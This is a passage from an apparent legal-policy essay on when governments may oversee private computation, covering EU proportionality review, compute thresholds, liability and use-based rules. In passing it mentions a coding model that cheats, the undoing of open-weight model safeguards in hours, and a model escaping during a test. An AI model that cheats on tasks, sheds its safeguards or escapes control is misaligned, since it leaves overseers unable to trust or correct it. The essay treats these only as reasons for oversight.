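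A developer can report what share of its chips it used for capability research without decrypting anything for the government. But this figure is less objective than it looks, because it depends on judgments about what counts as capability research, such as whether to include a project that stops a coding model from cheating.

Attestation crosses Lu's line harmlessly, because an approved program reads the encrypted training log but no official does. Lu favors such methods and accepts that without them governments face a tradeoff between the figures that are easiest to collect and those most closely tied to danger.

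### The European test

An American court first asks whether a rule restricts speech or involves a search, and the answer largely determines how closely it examines the rule. European courts apply one test more widely. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. A court checking proportionality asks:

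- whether the rule has a legitimate aim
- whether it can help to achieve that aim
- whether a less restrictive rule would work as well
- whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit

The Charter protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, so a developer could demand this review even of a simple reporting duty. The developer would often lose, because the EU's Court of Justice gives legislators a lot of freedom to regulate business.

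The EU's Court of Justice is much stricter about surveillance, and it has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications, though not their content, for at least six months. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public. Customer checks by compute providers would collect similar information, so a European version should let only the authorities see it. A report that a data center contains 100,000 chips doesn't identify anyone, so it would be easier to justify.

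### Five conditions

Defenders and critics of oversight disagree about how often it is justified, but the conditions they propose overlap. Together they would allow a rule triggered by computation if:

- the computation could do grave harm to other people
- its scale is a fair sign of that danger
- no less intrusive rule would work
- officials collect only the information they need
- an independent body can review their decisions, and legislators regularly review the rule

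Montana's definition of a compelling interest contains versions of the first and third conditions. Lu wants strict limits on what officials collect, as do Bernabei and colleagues. Supporters of compute thresholds treat scale as a sign of danger, which Hooker disputes. An annual company filing should meet all five conditions more easily than a ban on training a model.

### A home user and a university

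A hobbyist running four H100s at home, at 40 percent of full speed, would need about 200 years to complete 10^25 FLOP, so the scale of the computation gives no sign of danger. The hobbyist could still do harm, because undoing the safeguards of a small open-weight model, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, takes hours on one chip. But a rule that covered so little computation would also cover huge numbers of gamers, students and small businesses.

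Enforcing limits on home computing would mean monitoring people's homes. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when it read household electricity meters every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to look for crimes. A government looking for forbidden computation could not use that justification. Oversight of home computing therefore fails on scale, intrusiveness and the information it would require. Even MIRI's treaty, which would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, would not cover a hobbyist with a smaller setup.

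A university with 1,000 H100s could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in nine or ten months, but only if hundreds of researchers gave up their turns on the cluster to one team. Reaching 10^26 would take about eight years. Barkley and Chinault warn that licensing rules tied to compute thresholds could make it illegal for universities to train advanced models without approval. This objection doesn't apply to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require no approval and start at 10^26, but it is a fair one to MIRI's cap of 10^24, which this cluster would reach in a month.

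The university's biologists are a greater concern, since they could match the computation behind AlphaFold 2 in a few hours. The amount of computation is a poor sign of danger here as well. A committee that already reviews hazardous experiments could also review hazardous datasets, which would be less intrusive than monitoring every job on the cluster and more likely to find dangerous work.

### A cryptocurrency miner

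The size of a cryptocurrency mine is a fair sign of how much noise it makes and how much electricity it uses, but not of any greater danger. These harms can justify ordinary local rules, but the rules don't need to mention computation. A limit on noise or a charge for using the grid at busy times would be enough, and would also apply to an AI data center next door. If officials want to know how much electricity miners use, a periodic survey would require miners to disclose little information.

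### A phone maker

A phone maker that directs a computation on 100 million customers' devices may use hardly any computing power and still do serious harm. The number of devices is therefore a better measure of scale than computing power. EU law already uses a similar test for online platforms, which count as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

How serious the harm is depends on the question the company asks. Counting how often people use a slang word is harmless, while mapping the places where gay people meet could put them in danger. Requiring the company to get each phone owner's consent is less intrusive, but it doesn't protect people who refuse, because the company can find the same places using data from everyone else's phones.

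A duty to publish the purpose of each computation and who receives the result would meet the conditions without anyone having to see a customer's data or the company's code. These disclosures should be public, unlike the notices that the United Kingdom requires, so that customers and campaigners can object before the computation starts, as they did to Apple's plan to scan photos. Legislators could then ban particular purposes without a general power to approve what phones do.

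### A frontier developer

A company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP comes closest to meeting every condition. The feared harm is grave and would fall mainly on people outside the company. It could also begin before release, as California alleges it did during OpenAI's tests. Because new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs, scale is a fair but imperfect sign of danger. Officials could start with computing power figures, safety test results and incident reports, without inspecting the training data. The company could challenge their decisions in court.

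Critics can still argue that a less intrusive rule would work. The main candidates are liability for harm and rules on particular uses.

### Liability for harm

Liability is less intrusive because no official examines a company's computing until someone gets hurt. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

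A developer understands its models better than officials do and can choose the cheapest precautions, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation. But liability is a weak deterrent when a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. If a company worth $10 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can lose at most 5 percent of what the accident costs, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance could help. American nuclear plants have to contribute to a pool that covers about $16 billion of damage, but the government still licenses every reactor.

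Some victims could never bring a case. If someone used a model to help design a virus, investigators might not be able to identify the model, especially if anyone could download it. Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that have happened. But regulation would be fairly cheap too, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise.

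Liability therefore suits ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but comes too late for a catastrophe. It also works better with some oversight. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. If developers have to keep records of their training and tests, they will have evidence to disclose.

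### Rules on particular uses

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide or use systems to score people for loans or screen job applicants, however little computation those systems use. This works much better than any compute threshold for a lender that scores applicants on a laptop, because the rule applies where the harm occurs and doesn't restrict other uses of the same machine.

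Barkley and Chinault want the law to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. But they count Colorado's AI Act as an infringement, although it regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people and has no compute threshold. They object that it burdens small businesses, which may be true. Their objection suggests that some supporters of a right to compute would also oppose alternatives to compute thresholds.

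Rules on how AI is used come too late when the danger arises before any regulated use. They don't cover a model that is stolen from a laboratory or escapes during a test. They also do little about people who already intend to break the law, since designing a virus as a weapon is a crime with or without AI.

Neither alternative is enough for a frontier developer, so duties to report, test and secure its models are justified. Caps on training or research are harder to defend. Their supporters have to show that testing and reporting can't contain the danger, and they disagree about how much delay a cap would need to achieve. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk is narrower, but it depends on officials recognizing the risk in time. If AI research inside companies gets too fast for officials to do so, the case for a cap will be much stronger.

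### Abuse by governments

Officials could abuse the records and powers that oversight gives them. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the inspectors would be, how anyone could trust them and how they would keep the information secure. They raise the possibility that an agency such as the FBI could use chip-level checks to log chip use and location in a national database. A government with that database could find out which companies its critics rely on. If it could also suspend models, it could threaten a developer whose chatbot embarrassed it.

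Legal promises of confidentiality help only as long as legislators keep them. In 1942 the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. The Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. Collecting less information is a more durable safeguard, because a later government can't misuse records that don't exist.

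For the records that officials do need, legislators could copy the rules on tax returns, which restrict who may see them and make leaks a crime. They could also:

- give the power to suspend a model to a different agency from the one that collects the records
- require a court's approval within days of an emergency suspension
- set an expiry date, so that the powers end unless legislators renew them
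- publish how often officials demand records and how often companies challenge them

### Entrenching the largest companies

Oversight can protect the largest companies from competition because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would take 10 percent of a start-up's revenue of $20 million but only 0.01 percent of a large developer's revenue of $20 billion. Financial tests like those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework solve most of this problem by exempting the start-up. Regulators could also publish standard forms and pay for some of the testing, so a company would not need a big legal department to release its first large model.

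Leaving private computing unregulated can entrench large companies, just as oversight can. These companies own most of the chips, and a law against restricting computation protects the owner of a million chips far more than the owner of one. The effect of oversight on competition is therefore a reason to design it carefully, but a weak reason to do without it.

Governments could entrench themselves too, if the rules covered only private developers. A military laboratory that secretly trained the same model as a private company would pose many of the same dangers, and officials would gain power over companies without accepting limits on themselves. Publishing reports on such a laboratory might reveal too much to an enemy, but a legislative committee with security clearance could receive them, as committees already do for intelligence agencies.
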